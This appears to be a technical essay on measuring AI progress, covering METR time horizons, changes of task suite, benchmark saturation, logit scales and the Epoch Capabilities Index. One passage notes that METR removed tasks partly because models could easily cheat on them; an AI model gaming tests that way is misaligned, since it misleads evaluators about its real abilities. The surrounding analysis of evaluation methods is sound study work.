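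The suite had about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours. The choice of method therefore matters most for the model closest to the top of the range, which at the time was Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 0 |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 0.4 |
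| Use one value of β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 0.5 |
| Correct for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 0.7 |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 h 11 min | 0.7 |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1.2 |

Better results on short tasks would lower the 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. METR also tried curves that are less affected by such failures. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit, the most accurate version used a single β for all models.

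The human times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Even if this noise is random, it makes the longest times in the suite too high on average, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to appear among the longest. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. Horizons for models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, but the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 36%. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long, lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

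About 15% of the tasks have public instructions and solutions, which a model could have seen in training. Excluding them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10% but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of the difference came from a handful of research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

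These corrections can greatly change the doubling time estimated from two successive models. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. A rise from 5 to 12 hours in that time would mean the horizon was doubling every two months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes and the figure for Opus 4.5 was right, the horizon was doubling every four months.

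Errors in measured time horizons affect the trend much less when the series is long. In an invented series of eight models released two months apart, with horizons that double every four months, halving the last horizon lengthens the fitted doubling time to 4.8 months. In a series of 30 models over seven years, with a doubling time of seven months, the same change lengthens it to only 7.1 months. Similarly, METR's change of task suite in January 2026 left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days but, as METR reported, shortened the one since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

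### Uncertainty in human times and the doubling time

METR's main analysis treats the length of each task as exactly known. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption and included the uncertainty in task length when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. The reanalysis accounted for failed human attempts, tasks with only a few timings, and tasks no human had succeeded at.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Someone who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five hours to finish, so including failed attempts raises the estimated task lengths. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

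The doubling time changed so little partly because the horizons rose by similar percentages, between 28% and 47%. If every horizon had risen by the same percentage, the doubling time would not have changed. Even if the earliest model had the smallest increase and the latest model the largest, that would add only 0.2 doublings to a trend of more than ten.

METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the measured doubling time. Stronger people would finish sooner, so the long tasks would be recorded as shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had attempted them. The measured horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. If the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast, the measured trend would be missing one doubling. Adding it to ten measured doublings would shorten a seven-month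 doubling time to 6.4 months, but adding it to three recent ones would shorten a four-month doubling time to three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

### Test tasks and real work

A correct doubling time on METR's tasks might still be wrong for real work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR says a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. For instance, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks.

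If real work is harder than test tasks by the same factor at every length, time horizons in real work are shorter but double just as fast. If the difference in difficulty grows as tasks get longer, progress in real work is slower than METR's chart suggests.

Some evidence favours a constant gap. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at similar rates on more and less messy tasks. However, all of these tasks had automatic marking. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than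 people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on work that a computer can check, so the gap could widen if training concentrates on such work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is large and growing. Naam used models' ECI scores to predict their METR horizons, then compared the predictions with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam predicted a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and implies that the estimate was about 12 minutes. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

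OpenAI's figures also show a large gap, but they suggest rapid growth. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's curve, with a β between 0.6 and 1, that increase corresponds to a horizon three to six times as long, which would mean a doubling every three to five months, about as fast as METR's recent trend. The October figure implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and, with a β of 0.6, an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio.

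Naam's ratios are less reliable than the internal figures because they compare real results with predictions. METR measured an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours for Opus 4.6, so 26.7 hours by September would be a 22-fold rise in about seven months. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that are impossible whatever their length, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file, a model needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, that alone makes the 80% horizon about three times shorter. A constant share of impossible tasks can also slow growth in the 80% horizon while success on longer tasks rises quickly.

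OpenAI's data also have a selection problem, because they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. The success rate understates progress if researchers hand over harder work as models improve, and overstates it if they get better at choosing suitable tasks. The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The internal data are therefore good evidence that horizons in real work are much shorter, but not that they grow more slowly. To compare the growth rates, a company would have to give successive models the same sample of its real work.

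## What happens to a trend when the test changes

Tests eventually become too easy for models, and evaluators then replace them or add harder questions. Scores from before and after the change come from different tests, so a difference between the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress. Climate scientists deal with this problem through homogenisation, which means correcting a data series for changes in how it was measured so that early and late values are comparable.

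### Ships, buoys and the warming "hiatus"

In 2013, the IPCC reported that the Earth's surface had warmed only a third to a half as fast between 1998 and 2012 as it had since 1951. Researchers proposed physical explanations for this "hiatus", such as heat moving into the deep ocean. But the instruments had also changed, with floating buoys supplying a growing share of the sea temperature measurements that had once come mostly from ships.

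Ships give warmer readings of sea temperature than buoys. When scientists compared readings taken close together, those from buoys were 0.12°C lower on average. A constant mix of ships and buoys would not distort the trend, but a growing share of buoys lowers the average reading even if the sea has not cooled. For example, if the share rose from 20% to 60% in ten years, the record would contain a false cooling of 0.4 × 0.12°C, or about 0.05°C.

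In 2015, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a global temperature record that added 0.12°C to buoy readings. Subtracting 0.12°C from ship readings would have given the same trend, because either adjustment removes the same gap between the two. NOAA also gave buoys more weight because they are more accurate. It extended a correction for ship readings beyond 1941, where it had previously stopped, because some ships were still measuring the temperature of water hauled up in buckets. For 2000 to 2014, the new sea record showed 0.064°C per decade more warming than the old one. The ship correction contributed 0.030°C of this, the buoy offset 0.014°C and the extra weight for buoys 0.012°C.

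After NOAA corrected its data, the global warming trend for 1998 to 2012 more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.086°C per decade, while the trend since 1880 rose only from 0.065 to 0.068°C per decade. Fifteen years was still a short period, and the new trend was significant at the 10% level by the usual method but not when NOAA also allowed for errors in the yearly averages.

*Has NOAA ‘busted’ the pause in global warming?* (2015) called the result an outlier because temperatures higher in the atmosphere did not show the same recent warming. But air several kilometres up can warm at a different rate from the sea surface, so this comparison is a weak test of the ship and buoy corrections. Skeptical Science's *A Buoy-Only Sea Surface Temperature Record Supports NOAA’s Adjustments* describes a more direct test using a record made only from buoys, which needs no correction for the shift from ships.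 This record supported NOAA's new record over its old one when all three were compared over only the parts of the ocean that had buoys, about 40% in the mid-1990s and 70% later.

### METR's new tasks

METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new suite had 228 tasks, of which 102 were unchanged. METR removed or revised tasks mainly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

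METR's announcement gives both horizons for seven models, which show why the change shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
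| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The early models' horizons fell and the recent ones' rose, so the trend line became steeper. METR's two doubling times come from slightly different sets of models, but this isn't the main reason for the difference, because a line fitted to just these seven models gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old horizons and 138 days with the new ones.

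The two versions of GPT-4 account for about three quarters of the steepening. They have a large effect on the slope because they are the only models in the table from before 2025. Their horizons are also uncertain. Both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in task difficulty, so a small change in success rate can change the estimates a lot.

Across the seven models, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one, so the doubling time falls from 165 days to 131 (165 divided by 1.26). A single offset, like the 0.12°C for buoys, could not reconcile the two suites because it would leave the doubling time at 165 days.

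The old horizons may not need correcting. METR had no rigid rule for selecting its new tasks, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the new suite therefore measures a slightly different quantity. If so, the two suites can give different results without either being wrong. METR considers the new suite better overall, but that does not make the earlier estimate of 165 days a mistake.

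*METR Time Horizons* read the January figures as confirming that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but allowed that the choice of tasks could be responsible. For models released since 2024, the old suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The new suite gave 89 days, or about seventeenfold. Both suites therefore provide evidence that recent growth was faster than the long-run average, but the estimated size of the difference depends on which suite is used.

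### New tasks or new software

METR also changed the software that runs the tests. It replaced Vivaria, which it had built itself, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This software connects the model to its tools and manages each attempt, so it can affect the results. To measure the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. It also ran three of them on the new tasks with both, which gives four horizons for each, in minutes:

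| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon with both the old and the new software, but hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third with the new software alone and by about a third with the new tasks alone, but by less than half with both. The share of the drop attributed to the software therefore depends on which change the analyst considers first.

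METR also compared each model's scores task by task, which is more sensitive than comparing horizons because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes in horizons. The software also cannot explain the 35% fall in the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with the old software.

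Small effects on individual models can still change a trend. A line through the five models on the old tasks gives a doubling time of 122 days with Vivaria and 105 days with Inspect. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, the only one of the five released before 2025, and some of it may be chance variation between runs.

### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one. The change of suite could have made a real difference even though these intervals overlap. Each interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks, counting the revised ones. If those tasks happen to favour recent models, both doubling times come out too short, and much of this shared error cancels when an analyst compares them.

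For two estimates with unequal standard errors s₁ and s₂, the earlier formula for the standard error of a difference becomes

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

On a logarithmic scale, METR's intervals imply standard errors of about 13% and 10% for the two doubling times, which differ by 23%. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 16%, so it would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, a value chosen here for illustration, the standard error would be about 7.5% and the difference would be about three standard errors from zero. An analyst could estimate the real correlation by drawing tasks at random many times and calculating both doubling times from each draw, with each shared task either included in both suites or left out of both.

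The wide intervals are still the right ones for predicting results on another set of software tasks. For that purpose, 165 and 131 days are compatible.

### The November 2026 update

The January suite soon became too easy for the strongest models as well. In March, Cotra described it as nearly saturated, meaning that it could hardly tell those models apart. According to Newsroom America, the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers.

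Their doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. METR's earlier estimates, also in days, depend on both the suite and the starting date:

| Suite | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| January 2026 | 196, with old horizons for the earliest models | 131 | 89 |

The new doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months that METR first published. However, the first suite had already given 109 days for models released since 2024, so the new figure does not by itself show that progress has sped up since then. It is also only 16% shorter than the January suite's 131 days, a smaller change than the 21% by which January's change of suite shortened the doubling time since 2023. Newsroom America gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which is close to the January suite's figure since 2023 but not to METR's original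 result.

The first and last horizons alone give a rough check on the doubling time. METR puts the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. A fitted line uses all the models, so its result may differ a little. The starting point hardly depends on the test suite, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on the first suite and 60 minutes on the second.

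The latest horizon depends heavily on the new long tasks. If those tasks were easier for AI than their length suggests, and the comparable horizon were 13.5 hours, the same calculation would give a doubling every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times are robust to uncertainty in human completion times, but did not test the effect of choosing different tasks.

### How to change a test and keep the trend

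To connect a new test to an old trend, evaluators need to run the same models on both tests, including weak models as well as strong ones. If METR had rerun only the five models from 2025 in the table of horizons, it would have found an average increase of 23%. An analyst who raised all the earlier horizons by 23% would have kept the old doubling time of 165 days. METR needed the GPT-4 results to see how much the slope differs between the suites.

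The models also need the same prompts, tools and computing budgets on both tests. For its regular estimates, METR adapts the setup to each model. It tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex, and fixes spurious failures. After the main test, it checks whether the model was allowed enough tokens, the small units of text that models process. This is a reasonable way to measure what each model can do, but the resulting trend includes progress in agent programs as well as in models.

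A higher token limit can lengthen measured horizons, just as a better model can. Suppose horizons double every four months, and an evaluator introduces new tasks and a higher token limit together. If the higher limit alone doubles horizons, the year that includes the change will show four doublings instead of three, and the doubling time will appear to fall to three months. Running the same models under both limits would reveal the extra doubling.

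Publishing results for both versions of a test lets other people compare them. METR has released its data for both suites, so an analyst could recalculate horizons from the 102 unchanged tasks alone. Like the buoy-only record, this would avoid the change of instrument but cover less. The analyst would learn little about the newest models, because the first suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

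### What is lost when old models disappear

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer available to the public. It left out others because they had been far from the frontier, or because, like GPT-2 and GPT-3, they would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. It tested two OpenAI models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. Without the GPT-4 result, a line through the other six new horizons in the table gives a doubling time of 113 days instead of 138.

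Evaluators cannot run a new test on a model that is no longer available. METR's trend since 2019 still uses the original time horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which helps explain why the doubling time stayed at 196 days after the test suite changed. The unchanged doubling time is therefore weaker evidence of a stable trend than it appears.

Analysts cannot safely fill the gap with the conversion from the other models. The factor of 1.26 doublings would shorten GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to about 0.3 seconds, but that factor comes from models with horizons of several minutes or more, and all the tasks METR added came from a collection whose tasks take at least about a minute.

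Open-weight models avoid much of the problem, because anyone can keep a copy and run it again. For other models, companies could let evaluators keep using a model after withdrawing it from the public. While a model is still available, evaluators could also run it on tasks that might be included in future test suites, and store the result of every attempt.

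## Benchmark ceilings and the choice of scale

A benchmark's ceiling, or maximum score, distorts the trend well before evaluators replace the test. As scores approach the maximum, equal improvements in a model add fewer points, so steady progress looks like a slowdown.

### How a ceiling creates a false slowdown

Analysts often convert scores to logits to reduce this problem. The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

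logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% is zero logits, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. In an invented series of five models released a year apart, each scores one logit higher than the last. Their scores are 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3. Anyone looking only at the percentages would think progress had almost stopped.

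The conversion to logits cannot restore information that the test no longer provides. If a test has n questions, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of its logit is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). For 200 questions, that gives:

| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 0.51 |

The standard error of a 98% score is about 3.6 times smaller in points than that of a 50% score, but about 3.6 times larger in logits. On a 200-question test, a model that scores 98% has missed four questions. Getting two of those right would raise its logit by 0.70, while two more correct answers at 50% would raise it by 0.04. In the invented series, the first one-logit improvement is 4.7 standard errors and the last is 1.6, so a 200-question test could easily miss the last year of progress.

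A perfect score has an infinite logit, so analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower score. *The Price of Intelligence* uses 99.9%, or 6.9 logits. On a 200-question test, a model with one wrong answer scores 5.3 logits, so getting the last question right would count as an improvement of 1.6 logits. If the analyst used 99.75% instead, the same improvement would count as 0.7 logits.

### How common saturation is

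Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only benchmarks for saturation, selecting them mainly from AI developers' reports and highly cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, because it may still distinguish between better models later.

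They measure saturation with an index based on the five best scores:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. It was at least 0.7, which the study counts as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. But the index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a high value can mean either saturation or stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tasks, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only about 79%.

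The result also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues handled test size. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions in the standard error, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had 22. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Using all 500 questions would reduce the index to 0.14, which the study classes as low, although the gap between the first and fifth models would still be only 1.4 standard errors. When the researchers used the full test sizes for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

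A high saturation index was more common among benchmarks more than five years old (55%) than among those released in the past two years (43%), but this trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included several properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula lowers the index as the number of questions grows. If a test had four times as many questions and the scores stayed the same, an index of 0.8 would fall to 0.64.

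The study found no difference between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, so the study had little power to detect a difference.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%. The five models in the invented series would then score about 47, 69, 84, 90 and 93%. Their logits would rise by 0.92, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.38 from one model to the next, so the false slowdown would remain after the conversion to logits. Dividing each score by 0.95 before the conversion would restore the equal steps, but the analyst would need to know how many official answers were wrong.

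A benchmark's ceiling is hard to estimate from scores alone. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores on several benchmarks and estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the estimate was an impossible 104%. Checking the questions that strong models still fail is more informative. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject working solutions.

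Leaked questions raise scores instead. If a model that would otherwise have scored 50% saw the answers to 10% of the questions during training, it will score 55%. If only models trained after the benchmark's publication have seen the answers, the trend will include a one-off jump unrelated to ability.

*The Price of Intelligence* looked for signs of leaks in ten benchmarks that it used to put older and newer models on one capability scale. On six of the nine it could test, models from different release periods performed differently from what their estimated capability would predict. Leaks could cause this pattern, but so could other things. Removing these six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the study also uses the scale to estimate how fast AI prices have fallen for a given level of capability. Under two of the three ways of handling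 measurement error, the part of the price decline due to rising capability fell by about half. Removing suspect benchmarks can therefore change the distances between models on the scale even when their order barely changes.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that major developers had reported in their announcements and once from benchmarks they had not. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or two to three months of progress, but this gap was not significantly larger than the gaps produced by splitting the benchmarks at random. This is some evidence against large-scale gaming of scores, but questions can also leak from benchmarks that developers never report.

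### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Each benchmark separates models over a limited range of ability, so a long trend needs several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which converts logits back into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The equation resembles an item response model, which estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. However, the equation uses each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual questions.

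The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then searched for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The overlap between benchmarks makes this possible. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model A's capability is 2, because σ(2) is 88%, and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3, because σ(2 − 3) is 27%. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 4. Model B is two units better than model A, although it would have scored only 10 points higher on the easy benchmark.

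Model A's results alone cannot show that the hard benchmark has a slope of 1. If the slope were 2, the difficulty would be 2.5 and model B's capability would be 3, so its lead over model A would be half as large. A second model tested on both benchmarks could help show which slope is right. If it scored 95% on the easy one, its capability would be 3, and it should score 50% on the hard one if the slope is 1 but 73% if the slope is 2. However, 95% is close enough to the ceiling that a small error in the score would noticeably change the capability estimate. Linking the two benchmarks reliably requires models that score well away from both extremes on each.

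The equation does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every slope. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a different scale. GPT-5 was at about 2.7 on the original and, according to Lewis, is at 150 on the published one.

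The difficulty of a new, hard benchmark is hard to estimate because most models score near zero on it. If a model with a capability of 0 scores 2%, the benchmark could have a difficulty of 3.9 and a slope of 1, or a difficulty of about 2 and a slope of 2. The researchers think their statistical model somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The estimates improve once some models score in the middle of the range, which can also shift the estimated capabilities of the strongest models.

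The average rate of progress depends only moderately on which benchmarks are in the data. In repeated runs that left out random benchmarks, 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. The main analysis starts in 2023, and adding the sparse earlier data lowers the rate to 0.42.

### The objection that capability has no natural units

Lewis's objection that no capability scale guarantees equal units applies to these rates too. Under the logistic function, going from 27% to 50% is as large an improvement as going from 50% to 73%, but another function would space the models differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The data therefore cannot show which is right. Lewis considers the choice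 of function a minor problem for the overall shape of the trend, and is more concerned by the assumption that benchmark curves differ only in difficulty and slope.

The units need interpretation, even for jumps between well-known models. By the paper's estimates, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although many people were more impressed by the first. The researchers suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimate for GPT-3 unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the units never measured how impressive an improvement is.

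Time horizons raise the same difficulty. If capability were proportional to horizon length, the increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Lewis finds the logarithmic scale more plausible, and suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in the difficulty models can handle would produce exponential growth in their horizons.

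### What survives a change of scale

A claim that capability has risen does not depend on the units. If one model is better than another, it stays better on any scale that preserves the order of models. A claim that progress has accelerated is different, as the invented series shows:

| Year | Logits | Score | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
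| 4 | 3 | 95% | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 55 |

All three columns show the same five models in the same order, but progress is steady in logits, slows in percentages and accelerates in odds.

Calculus gives the general rule. Let x be capability on the old scale and g(x) capability on the new one, where g is smooth and always increasing. Then:

new rate = g′(x) × old rate

new acceleration = g′(x) × old acceleration + g″(x) × (old rate)²

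Since g′ is positive, a positive rate stays positive on the new scale. But g″, which describes how the new scale bends relative to the old one, can have either sign, so changing scales can create an acceleration where there was none or cancel one that existed on the old scale.

A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. Suppose progress jumps from one logit a year to two on a particular date. On any smooth scale, the rate just after that date is still double the rate just before, because changing the scale multiplies both by the same g′. Only a scale with a sharp bend at that level of capability could create or hide the jump. A handful of models may be too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual acceleration, so this argument depends on good data around the date of the change.

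Lewis proposes that the scales became distorted in 2024, when both the ECI and METR's time horizons appear to have sped up. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about that time, and they suited the new reasoning models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. METR's suite similarly combines single-step tasks that take seconds with longer software tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would produce faster gains in score once models reached them. The ECI and the time horizon could then show the same acceleration because they share a flaw, in which case analysts could not count them as independent confirmation.

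This is still a hypothesis, as Lewis acknowledges. The ECI model estimates a slope for each benchmark, so it can allow for steeper new benchmarks as long as they all follow the logistic curve. METR's method is more likely to be distorted by steeper new tasks, because it estimates one slope per model and none for separate groups of tasks. Analysts could test the explanation by checking whether the acceleration also appears on a fixed set of tasks that old and new models have both attempted and that are not too easy or too hard for either group.

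### Replies to the objection

A scale without natural units can still be useful if it predicts something else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with METR time horizons, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a line based on GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. In this fit, each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so at 0.55 units a year the horizon would double about every four months.

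The link to time horizons makes the index easier to interpret, but it is weak evidence that the units are evenly spaced. Lewis found that models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, and ranks don't measure the distances between models. Two scales can therefore agree closely and still differ in whether they show progress speeding up.

Another reply is to use a quantity that already has units. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, so the claim that the horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven has a definite meaning, whatever the right scale for capability is. The claim applies only to the tasks in METR's suite, though. Lewis makes a similar case for money and other economic measures, which are closer to what people care about. But revenue and productivity also depend on prices, competition and how quickly companies adopt AI, so they cannot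 replace capability measurements.

### Whether one number is enough

The ECI also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. That number loses little information if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything. Krakauer tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, that combination accounted for 90% of the variation in the raw scores and 77% in the residuals, which exclude the shared improvement over time.

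The share also fell between periods, from 92% for the seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for the seven released between April and September 2024. A version of the analysis with four benchmarks gave 64% for the later models, but only four of them had complete data. Krakauer found no second dimension larger than chance would produce in any group large enough to test, and the group of four was too small.

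Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, but saturation could produce a similar one. Suppose four benchmarks measure the same ability, models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and random errors have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86, and the main component accounts for 90% of the variation. If the ceiling reduces the standard deviation of true scores to 2 points while the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the main component's share to 63%. The models would seem to have become more specialised even though the benchmarks still measured a single ability.

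*One Capability or Many?* has more recent data, from a leaderboard in July 2026. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, one component accounted for 79% of the variation, and the standard test again found no second dimension. The study also predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work from the other scores. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, while a three-dimensional description explained 81%. This improvement was statistically significant with linear prediction methods, but the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees. A single number still captures most of the differences between models, though probably not all of them.

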